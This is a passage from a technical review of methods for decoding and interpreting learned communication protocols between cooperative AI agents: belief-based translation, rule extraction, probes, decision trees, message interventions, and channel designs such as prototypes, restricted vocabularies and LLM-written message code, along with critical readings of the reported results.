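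Even a game as large as Hanabi can have a protocol that people can state. FireFlower, whose conventions are written down, scores less than a point below the Bayesian Action Decoder. Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a five-player program that uses one hint to recommend a move to each of its four partners. It numbers the recommendations and adds them in modular arithmetic, much like the code for the hats riddle with eight colours, and averages 22.56 points. People designed both protocols, though, and a learned policy may have no description that short.

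## Methods that decode messages without reading plots by eye

Most of the decodings so far relied on a person inspecting the data. Sukhbaatar and colleagues labelled CommNet's clusters by looking at where the cars stood, and David Wu found Hanabi conventions by going through games. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, called this kind of analysis largely ad hoc. Researchers grouped the situations in which agents sent similar messages, then tried to attach a meaning to each group by hand. Andreas and colleagues wanted to automate this by translating the agents' vectors ("neuralese") into English.

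### Matching messages by belief

Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, but no one can write such pairs for English and neuralese because nobody speaks both. Andreas and colleagues instead used records of agents playing a game with each other and of people separately playing the same game. They treated two messages as having the same meaning if both would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

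Write $x_a$ for what the speaker sees, $x_b$ for what the listener sees and $z$ for the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\, p(x'_a, x_b)}$$

Here $p(z \mid x_a)$ is the probability that the speaker sends $z$ after seeing $x_a$. It comes from a second network trained to imitate the messages if the speaker is an agent, or from a model fitted to what people said during play if the speaker is a person.

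The score for translating $z$ as $z'$ is the average divergence between the two beliefs:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big) \mid z, z' \big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a) \ln \frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The average gives most weight to situations in which a speaker might use either message. The program translates each vector as the phrase with the lowest score. (An exact score would require a sum over every possible state, so it samples some.)

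Unlike counting which phrases and vectors turn up in the same situations, this method can choose a rare phrase if it carries the right information. As an invented example, suppose an agent sends a certain vector whenever its car is in the junction, which is 20% of the time. Human drivers say "ok" 60% of the time wherever they are. They say "in junction" 10% of the time when they are in the junction and never elsewhere. Counting would translate the vector as "ok", the more common phrase in the junction. But a listener learns nothing about the speaker's position from "ok", so it scores $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$, while "in junction" gets the better score of 0.

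### When belief and action give different translations

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by the action they produce in a listener. They show with three shapes that this can give a different answer. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the speaker's shape. These shapes fit their description:

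| Shape | Size | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Large | "square" | "few" |
| Hexagon | Large | "hexagon" | "many" |
| Octagon | Small | "octagon" | "many" |

Speakers of the first language always succeed, while speakers of the second succeed at most two-thirds of the time because "many" covers both a large shape and a small one. The next step is to translate "hexagon" into the second language.

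| Translation | Belief in square, hexagon, octagon | Divergence from "hexagon" | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "few" | 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | Large, which is correct |
| "many" | 0, ½, ½ | $\ln 2 = 0.69$ | Either |

Matching beliefs gives "many", while matching actions gives "few". Hearing "few" leads the listener to pull the correct lever by convincing them that the shape is a square. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

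That choice can reduce reward, but they proved a limit on the loss. If the score of every translation is at most $D$, a listener who receives translations gets, on average, at most $\sqrt{2D}$ less reward than a native listener would. The theorem covers games with one message and one action. The reward must lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and what the two players see, and the listener must choose the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. The printed proof also treats the listener's observation as independent of the message, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition.

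Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event. Switching from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. The proof switches beliefs twice, once to compare the two actions under the translated belief and once to return to the true one, so the loss is at most $2\delta$. Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$, so the loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

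The bound is loose. A reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $D$ reaches 0.5. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a bound of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.69} = 1.18$. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, $D$ has to be 0.005 or less.

### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, both players see a pair of colours or bird photographs, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. In the third, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. *Translating Neuralese* took its human messages for the driving game from 382 games between paid online workers, who could send one to three words at a time.

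A statistical model of a human listener interpreted the English translations. Its choices matched those of real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games. For driving, the listener had to pick which of two situations the speaker had been in. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would score 0.50. It combines the paper's results with the labels on Andreas and colleagues' slides.

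| Speaker, listener and translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, none needed | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human to model human, none needed | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model human, by co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model human, by belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human to agent, by co-occurrence | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human to agent, by belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

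Translation worked well for colours. One vector was translated as "magenta, hot, rose" and another as "olive, puke, pea", and the model human did slightly better with the translations than with real human descriptions. Translation worked less well for driving. The agents beat guessing by 35 percentage points when they read each other's messages, but by only 7 when the messages were translated into English.

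Andreas and colleagues also replayed the moves of human drivers and gave an agent translations of the drivers' messages. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents. But the completion rate was 67% with both belief matching and co-occurrence and 64% with random translations, so the drivers could usually complete the task without understanding each other.

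A dictionary of this kind can only contain phrases that people used. If no human player ever mentioned parity, a vector that meant "odd" would get some other phrase, however poor the match. The belief formula also describes an ideal listener who knows the sender's habits, not the network that receives the message. The method therefore produces well-founded labels for the sender's messages, but no rule for how the receiver responds to them.

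In a follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for structure among the translated vectors and found simple transformations of them that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or". Unlike a list of labels, these transformations can apply to messages that nobody has translated yet.

Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, worked from the other end. Their decoder sees the messages and the listener's moves but never what the speaker saw, and it assumes that the listener plays well. Suppose a listener on a grid hears a message and moves right, right and up. The goal can't be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row, or a good player would have moved differently. Each further episode with the same message rules out more squares. A network trained on this principle found the exact goal for 12 of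 25 messages, came within one step for another 12 and within two steps for the last. This was a friendly test. Cope and McBurney assigned the messages themselves, and the decoder had access to the policy that produced the moves. (The paper describes 4-bit messages, but there are only 16 of those, so 25 distinct messages must have needed more bits.)

### Rules from labelled messages

If messages are strings of symbols and a researcher can list what the speaker saw, a program can look for rules linking the two. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) does this for a game in which a speaker describes an image and a listener picks it out from a set. ASRD takes a list of messages, each with the attributes of its image, such as the shapes it contains. The researcher can add "hyperattributes" derived from these,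 such as whether both shapes are filled in.

In an invented example, an agent sends 7-1-4 for a blue box, 7-1-5 for a blue circle, 7-2-4 for a red box and 7-2-5 for a red circle. ASRD picks one attribute, say colour, and groups the messages by its value. It then finds the positions whose symbol never changes within a group. Blue messages always start with 7-1 and red ones with 7-2. When several positions are constant, ASRD records them as a combination. It then discards any position that is the same in every group, here the 7. This leaves the rule that a 1 in second place goes with blue and a 2 with red. Grouping by shape gives a similar rule for the third place.

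Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained ten speakers and ten listeners on drawings of two shapes. There were five shapes and four spatial relationships, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 4 = 100$ kinds of drawing. With one way of processing the images, seven of the ten positions in every message were constant. ASRD found these patterns in the other three:

| First | Second | Third | What the drawing contains |
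|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Varies | Varies | Two outlined circles |
| 12 | 10 | Varies | Outlined squares or crosses |
| Varies | Varies | 10 | Two filled squares |
| Varies | 10 | 10 | Two filled circles |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | A filled square and a filled circle |

None of the rules includes the spatial relationship, which helps explain why listeners chose the right drawing only 23.5% of the time. They could not tell apart drawings with the same shapes in different arrangements.

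The second dataset contained about 65,000 cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects. On these, listeners were right about 95% of the time, and ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per speaker. But in the case that Vanderplaetse and colleagues describe, each rule used nearly the whole message to identify one value of one attribute, such as skateboarding, so the rules amount to a list of cases, like most of the possible codes for ten digits.

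They acknowledge that ASRD struggles with such codes, sometimes leaves the values of overlapping hyperattributes undetermined, and depends on well-structured data. Another limit is that the rules map images to messages, so a symbol doesn't always identify what the speaker saw. For example, 12 in first position appears for circles, squares and crosses. ASRD also requires a position to be constant without exception, so for the drawings Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any message that made up less than 15% of what a speaker sent for a given kind of drawing. The resulting rules describe only typical messages.

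Parity is harder for ASRD to detect. Grouping the first answers in the hats riddle by the colour of any one hat leaves both "red" and "blue" in every group. ASRD would therefore find no rule, even though the code can be stated in one sentence, unless the researcher had already thought of parity and listed it as a hyperattribute.

### Probes

Messages made of real numbers rarely repeat exactly, so searching them for constant positions doesn't work. The usual tool is a probe, a small network trained to predict some fact about the state from the message alone. If the probe predicts well on messages outside its training data, the messages contain that fact in some form.

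In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) probed teams of three agents that had to find a goal on a $15 \times 15$ grid. Each agent saw a $3 \times 3$ patch and sent four numbers per step. They compared four training methods. The first was DIAL, and the second rewarded agents for acting differently when messages arrived than when the messages were zeroed. The third was autoencoding, which trains each agent to send messages from which it can reconstruct its own view. The fourth was their own contrastive method, which makes messages from nearby steps of one episode similar and messages from different episodes dissimilar.

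One probe predicted whether the sender could see the goal (chance accuracy is 50%). The other predicted which of five regions a visible goal was in (chance accuracy is 20%).

| Training | Goal visible, one-layer probe | Goal visible, two-layer probe | Region, one-layer probe | Region, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 94.2% | 99.5% | 52.3% | 68.2% |
| Listening reward | 96.9% | 98.9% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
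| Autoencoding | 96.3% | 99.8% | 48.2% | 76.1% |
| Contrastive | 87.7% | 97.8% | 79.2% | 91.3% |

The contrastive team also found the goal fastest. Lo and colleagues suggest that the other teams may have announced only that they had found it, which would change where partners searched without giving them a direction. The probe results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since the probes identified the region from every other team's messages far more often than chance. They don't show whether partners used that information.

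The size of the probe affects how much it can decode. A second layer added 28 points for the autoencoding team's goal region and 12 for the contrastive team's. A large enough probe may decode information that the receiver could never extract, while a small one may miss information that the receiver uses. Lo and colleagues chose two layers because the agents read each other's messages with a network of that size, and matching the probe to the receiver seems the right principle.

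A probe trained on one agent's messages may also fail on another's, because these agents did not share parameters. To check for a common code, Lo and colleagues fed the same observations to every agent and measured the cosine similarity of the messages, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.92 for contrastive teams, 0.85 for autoencoding and 0.50 for DIAL. All four numbers in a message lie between 0 and 1, so even unrelated messages would have an average similarity of about 0.77 if the numbers were evenly spread, or about 0.45 if they were all close to 0 or 1. DIAL's agents may therefore have had no common code, in which case anyone decoding their messages would need a dictionary for each agent.

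### Extracting a decision tree

Tree extraction comes closest of these methods to a complete decoding, because a decision tree can play the game in place of the network, while a dictionary or a probe cannot. Poupart and colleagues describe VIPER, the best-known tree extraction method for a single agent, and note that other researchers have extended it to teams.

VIPER fits a decision tree that imitates a trained network. It runs the network, records the network's action in each state and fits a tree to the record. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead to states that the network would not have reached. VIPER looks up what the network would do in those states, adds them to the record and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward, as estimated by the network. For a team that communicates, each tree would have to produce messages as well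 as actions. The researcher could then let the trees play together and compare their score with the networks'.

Poupart and colleagues warn that such methods need a lot of computation and scale poorly to large models. Even in a small game, the size of the tree depends on which tests it may use. The switch riddle's tree has only six branches partly because one test, whether the visitor has been in the room before, summarises a whole history. Without such a test, a short rule can need an enormous tree. For example, a tree that announces parity in the hats riddle by checking one hat at a time needs a separate endpoint for every possible line-up.

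Extracted rules can also look right but misdescribe behaviour. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from eight networks that had separately learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. For two of the networks, the rules agreed in all 77 conditions they shared. Yet in 10,000 new states, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. This may be because each rule covered a whole cell of a coarse grid, while the networks responded to exact positions and speeds. A policy that combined the rules of all eight networks averaged 206 points out of 500, although four of the networks scored 500 on their own. The study involved no messages or trees, but a tree extracted from a communicating team also needs to be checked against the network's choices in new situations and against its score.

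### Changing the message

Translation by belief, ASRD and probes would all give the same results if no messages reached the receivers. Lowe and colleagues showed that agents' symbols can predict their own next actions even when the partner receives only random symbols. Finding out what a message does therefore requires changing it.

In 2025, Poupart and colleagues observed that work on learned messages may consist of finding patterns, or of aligning different agents' vectors to identify similar messages. They briefly suggested using causal interventions to learn how agents get meaning from the messages they receive, but gave no procedure.

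Liu has since run such a test on about the smallest cooperative task possible. A sender sees a private label, even or odd, and the receiver must act on the message alone. Over six runs of 100,000 decisions each, receivers were right 99.9% of the time with the true messages, 50.3% with shuffled messages and 50.0% with none. When Liu replaced messages while holding the rest of the situation fixed, the probability of the receiver's action changed by 0.998 on average, which is only possible if nearly all the replacements stood for the other label. In the run that Liu examined symbol by symbol, the second symbol carried almost all the information.

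Two easier analyses had produced high but meaningless scores. One looked up which symbol went with which action, but part of the network read the action directly from the first symbol, so a match was guaranteed. The other estimated how much the whole message revealed about the label and got the maximum, 1 bit. Most messages were too rare for this estimate to work, because a message that occurs once in a sample always appears to predict its label perfectly. The intervention at first showed no effect, after only 79 training updates. Liu saw a clear effect only in a run with 12,500 updates.

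Studies that replace messages differ in what they substitute. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests trained agents with both random values and zeros. Either may be unfamiliar to the receiver, a problem Lowe and colleagues warned about for all-zero messages. Zhang and Emu cite language-model researchers who prefer replacements from normal use to added noise. *LatBridge* (2026) studies language models that exchange internal vectors, and replaces those vectors with ones from another problem of the same type, matched in length and scale. As the share of replaced vectors rose from none to all, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 22.7% to 0.4% for one family of receivers.

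A fall in the score shows that the receiver relied on the message, but not that the message's label is right. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that also checks the content. One language model is given the number of the slot it needs a code for, out of ten, and the other is given the table of codes but not the slot number. The experimenter changes an entry in the table and checks whether the first model's answer changes to the new code. If the change merely disrupted the first model, its answer would also be wrong, but it would rarely match the new code.

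An intervention can also test when a message matters. The maze agents in *Decentralized Master-Mind* keep revising their intentions and broadcasting them to their neighbours. In one test, each agent kept revising its intention, but its neighbours repeatedly received only the first version. Performance fell to about the level of teams whose messages left out intentions. The first intention was therefore of almost no use without the updates, even though it had the right form and came from the right agent.

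## Channels designed to make protocols readable

The methods above all start from whatever code training produced. Designers can also narrow the channel or add a training objective so that the agents settle on a code people can read. DIAL's channel noise is a mild example, since it pushes signals into two clusters that a single bit can represent.

### Three channels for one question game

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) varies the channel between two agents playing a guessing game. The answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The questioner cannot see the object but knows which two attributes to report, such as shape and colour. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names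 the two values. The team earns 1 point if both are right and loses 10 otherwise.

Kottur and colleagues trained each team on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. Every team reached 100% on the training objects, so the restrictions did not reduce reward there.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Both values right on unseen objects | What the answers meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
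| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | Two answers together name a whole object |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | Two answers together name a pair of values |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | Each answer names one value |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. Two answers can form 4,096 pairs, so an object could have several names. For example, both 14-31 and 40-1 meant a filled red triangle. An object that never came up in training had no agreed name.

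The questioner used its first symbol to indicate both attributes at once (X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, Z for colour and style). The answerer then used its two replies jointly to pick one of 16 combinations, so neither reply meant anything alone. The agents did this even though there were twelve answer symbols, enough for one per value.

Only the third team had a code that people could read symbol by symbol. The questioner sent Y to ask for shape, X for colour and Z for style, and a 1 in reply to X always meant blue. To learn the shape and colour of a red square, the questioner sent Y, received 2 (square), then sent X and received 4 (red).

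In fact, no other kind of code could earn a perfect score on all 64 objects through that channel. Two answers from four symbols make 16 pairs, exactly as many as there are combinations of two values. When the team has to report colour and shape, neither answer can therefore depend on style. There are three pairs of attributes and only three pairs of question symbols, so each symbol has to serve for two pairs of attributes. A symbol that serves for colour and shape, and also for colour and style, can only ask about colour. (This assumes that the second question doesn't depend on the first answer. The conclusion holds without that assumption, but the proof is longer.)

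An answerer with memory could avoid this by treating the first question as the name of the whole task, as the second team's answerer did. Four symbols alone would therefore probably not have been enough. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in one step, so their experiment doesn't show the effect of each change separately.

The test was small. The percentages fit 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, with six tasks for each of 13 unseen objects. Someone who followed the third team's table would have answered all 78 correctly, while the networks missed about a quarter. In most of the errors, the answerer replied to the right question with the wrong value. The table therefore fully decodes the network only on the training objects.

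### Fewer symbols and fewer messages

Li and colleagues compared real-valued messages with two discrete kinds, a single symbol from a list and a string of bits. In CommNet's lever game, real-valued messages scored highest and 32-bit strings came next. In the predator game, 32-bit strings matched real-valued messages. But 32 bits allow about 4 billion messages, far more than the roughly 20,000 words that Li and colleagues say a native English speaker knows. Single symbols from much shorter lists scored somewhat lower in those two games. In a third task, where two-legged robots carry a package together, single symbols did about as well as real-valued messages.

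Li and colleagues also had a person choose the messages for one of four predators, from a set of 16. They plotted observations from earlier play so that similar ones lay close together, and coloured each by the message the network had sent. The person found where a new observation fell on the plot and picked the most likely message there. Over 20 episodes, the team scored a little less than when the network chose, but more than with random messages. This shows that people can look up which message the sender would use for an observation, but not that they understood the code, since a program that matched colours could have done the same.

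In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Pittsburgh restricted both what agents send and how often they send it. Each message is one of a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and a penalty keeps agents within a message budget. In a traffic junction task with blind cars, teams that sent real-valued vectors at every step succeeded 99.7% of the time. Using prototypes lowered this to 95.9%, and sending them on about a quarter of the steps lowered it further to 93.1%.

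The same researchers tested prototypes in a game where a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child, who sends a token to indicate its location. The agents used nine prototypes, each for a patch of neighbouring cells, and nearby patches tended to have similar vectors. The distance between two prototypes accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between the locations they represented. Distances between ordinary symbols can't reflect distances on the grid, because the symbols are all equally far apart.

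Seventy-six people then played 20 rounds in each role with an agent as partner. The tokens appeared as on-screen buttons. For half of the players, nearby buttons had similar prototypes, and for the other half the researchers assigned tokens to the buttons at random. The first group's teams took 12.74 steps on average and the second group's took 13.64.

Most of that gap came from rounds where the person was the child and sent the tokens (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to read them, the two groups did not differ significantly (about 12.4 and 12.7 steps, worked back from the averages). So the trial is better evidence that prototypes are easy to send than that they are easy to read. The teams' scores did not visibly improve with practice. People chose faster over time, but some of that could be because they got used to the screen.

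A second trial, with 126 people, put a human driver among five to nine agents at the junction. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the cells where other cars might be, so the drivers didn't have to read the messages themselves. People got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages at every step, 80.1% when they sent them half the time, and 79.1% when they sent them 30% of the time. People evidently cope better with fewer warnings, but the trial can't show whether sparse messages are easier to decode.

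They may be harder. The cars announced themselves when they entered, then sent messages only at key points, which depended on their direction of travel. They sent the same prototype in different lanes, whether they were about to move or brake, so what a message conveys depends partly on when it arrives and what the receiver remembers. A dictionary of prototypes leaves out this timing and memory, and the screen could show only the probability that a car was in each cell.

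### Tying messages to what the sender sees

Another approach controls the content of messages without changing the size of the channel. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), each agent turns the image it sees into 128 numbers and compresses those into a short discrete message. A decoder network tries to recover the 128 numbers from the message. Training reduces the recovery error alongside the usual reinforcement learning, and no gradients pass between agents.

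Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to help agents learn to communicate at all. Their teams consistently outperformed the alternatives they tried, so grounding did not visibly reduce reward. Each sender also comes with its own decoder, which helps anyone studying the protocol. A researcher can feed in a message and get an estimate of what the sender saw, although as 128 numbers instead of a picture. But Lin and colleagues note that agents trained this way may use different symbols for the same things, so each agent needs a separate dictionary. The gain in readability may also be modest, since Lo and colleagues' two-layer probes identified the goal's region only somewhat more often from autoencoded messages than from DIAL's.

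Reconstruction also rewards describing whatever stands out in the image, which may not be what the partner needs. In colour-digit MNIST, the best use of the single bit is to send the digit's parity. An autoencoder would probably use it to send colour instead, because colour affects every pixel of the digit. That message would be easy to read, but it would halve the team's reward.

### A vocabulary that its designer could read

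In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) claims that a design called Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformers (DIAT) produces a language humans can understand. The speaker and the listener are both transformers, networks that process a sequence with attention. Despite the "Differentiable" in the name, no gradients pass between them.

In the main experiment, the speaker sees one of six shapes in red or blue and sends one of six letters per turn, for up to four turns. The listener sees all the letters so far and guesses after each one. The round ends when the guess is right, and the reward discourages long exchanges. Bhardwaj tabulated the words that the agents settled on:

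| | Square | Diagonal cross | Vertical line | T | Upright cross | Horizontal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | d | e | b | ee, eee | be | bb, bbb |
| Blue | f | a | c | aa, aaa | ca | cc, ccc |

There is a real rule here. Exchanging d with f, e with a and b with c turns every red word into the blue word for the same shape, so the letters give the colour and their pattern gives the shape. (The rule has exceptions. Bhardwaj's separate lists of words by colour and by shape include "cabc" and "ffd", which mix the two sets of letters.)

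Bhardwaj also finds meaning in the patterns. On this reading, the two lines share a letter because one is the other rotated, and the word for the upright cross combines the words for a vertical line and a diagonal cross. A simpler explanation may lie in the rules of the game. With six letters and twelve objects, only six objects can have a one-letter word, and the other six need a second turn. When the listener hears "b", it guesses a red vertical line. If the round continues, that guess was wrong, and a second "b" may only be a cue for the next guess. Part of the meaning would then lie in the number of turns, and the shared letter would have nothing to do with the lines' similar shapes.

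No experiment shows which of these readings is right. The evidence that the language is "human-understandable" is Bhardwaj's own interpretation of the tables, plus a map of the agents' internal vectors for the six letters. On the map, the listener's "red" letters lay near each other, but the speaker's did not. Nobody else tried to read or use the language, and Bhardwaj did not test it on combinations of shape and colour left out of training.

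DIAT also struggled as the tasks grew. With three letters, the agents found correct words for nine of ten objects. With a much larger vocabulary, they found consistent words for only a small fraction of the objects. When the speaker had to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a 3 × 3 grid, only two of the 27 possible strings came to have a stable meaning, and each referred to a region of the grid. Rescuers found the survivor in 65% of rounds, against 34% for the baseline. With an added obstacle, they succeeded in 39%, against 32% for the baseline. Bhardwaj gives no scores for DIAL or CommNet on these tasks, so it is unknown how much the design reduces performance, if at all.

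### Messages in human language and in program code

Agents trained on a language people already know may not use its words as people do, which would make their messages harder to understand. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* cites several attempts and reports that agents trained to use natural language often do worse with people than with each other.

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attempt, a 2024 method by Li, Mahjoub and colleagues in which agents imitate conversations between language models. The language models must interact with the environment at every step, which takes a lot of computation, and the method works best in environments that programs can describe in text.

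Bae and colleagues use a language model only beforehand, to write the protocol as a Python function that turns observations into messages. The model receives a description of the task and of each number that agents observe. After it writes the function, a separate network tries to reconstruct the true state from each agent's history and messages. The model uses the results to revise the code twice, first to add missing information and then to help agents that know less than the others.

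In one of their tasks, a battle in the video game StarCraft II, an Overseer can see an enemy that ten teammates have to attack together. The first version of the code sends 14 numbers: the enemy's horizontal and vertical offset from the Overseer, a flag for whether it is visible, and eleven entries that identify the sender. The feedback showed that the teammates could not work out where the Overseer was, so the next version added clues to its position.

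This readability did not reduce reward. In three battles with randomised armies, the teams won 67.9%, 58.0% and 42.2% of the time, compared with 29.7%, 22.6% and 15.5% for TarMAC and 61.7%, 48.4% and 34.8% for QMIX, which sends no messages.

The sender's half of the protocol is written as code, so it can be read without decoding. Bae and colleagues write that even non-experts can follow it, though they report no test with readers. The receiver's half is still opaque, because one neural network combines the messages with the agent's history into an internal vector and another picks the action. Performance depends considerably on this half. In a set of StarCraft tasks, removing one of the receiver network's training terms lowered the average win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%. Undoing both revisions of the code lowered it slightly less, to 68.5%.

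### Whether low entropy makes messages clearer

Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training agents with a penalty on the entropy of their messages. For a message with entries $m_k$, they define

$$p_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\sum_j |m_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k, \qquad \text{index} = \frac{H}{\text{success rate}}$$

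and treat a low index as a sign of efficient communication.

This entropy measures how evenly a vector's magnitude is spread over its entries, not how much information the vector conveys. If an agent always sends (1, 1, 1, 1), its messages have an entropy of 2 bits but convey nothing. If it instead sends (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1) to signal which of four situations it is in, each message has an entropy of zero but lets its partner identify the situation.

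*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) tests the penalty on five cars at a small traffic junction. It uses CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net, MAGIC and GA-Comm, the last two of which use attention to choose the links between agents. This report adds the last column below, which multiplies the index by the success rate to recover the entropy.

| System | Success without and with the penalty | Index without and with | Implied entropy in bits |
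|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 74%, 90% | 7.5, 5.5 | 5.6, 5.0 |
| TarMAC | 76%, 96% | 7.71, 6.86 | 5.9, 6.6 |
| MAGIC | 89.3%, over 99.9% | 6.71, 5.59 | 6.0, 5.6 |
| IC3Net | 85%, over 98% | 5.67, 5.21 | 4.8, 5.1 |
| GA-Comm | About 94%, about 94% | 5.21, 5.21 | 4.9, 4.9 |

The penalty did not reduce reward, and four of the five systems improved. But the index can fall just because success rises, and for TarMAC and IC3Net the entropy itself seems to have gone up. Even CommNet's 5.0 bits correspond to a vector spread evenly over about 31 entries, too many to plot on a page.

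The experiment doesn't show that the messages became clearer, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could read them. It also doesn't show that the messages took less bandwidth to send, because the penalty leaves the number of entries in each vector unchanged. A much stronger penalty might make messages easier to decode by concentrating each one in two or three entries, but nobody has demonstrated this.

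The 2025 paper also proposes penalising similar messages from different agents, to encourage the agents to specialise. This could make decoding harder, because agents with separate networks could reduce the penalty by each developing their own code.

### What restrictions cost and what they leave open

On this evidence, lost performance is a weak objection to restricted channels. The blind cars lost less than seven percentage points with prototypes and a tight budget, Kottur and colleagues' teams lost nothing in training, and code-written messages raised the win rate. However, restricted channels compare best in tasks where agents have little to report, and scores in Li and colleagues' lever game rose with the number of possible messages.

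Keeping the meaning inside the symbols is harder. The blind cars' messages depended on timing, DIAT's words may depend on the number of turns, and CommNet's silences and Li and colleagues' attention weights could carry information. A dictionary of symbols would leave out any such information. Kottur and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the answerer's memory. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so the same reply had to mean the same thing in both.

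That solution can slow agents down where timing carries useful information. In the switch riddle, the prisoners need to know the date to read the learned code. Michael Hartley's token rule removes that need, because On always means that a token is waiting to be picked up. But three prisoners using his rule take nearly twice as long on average, which is longer than the learning task allows.
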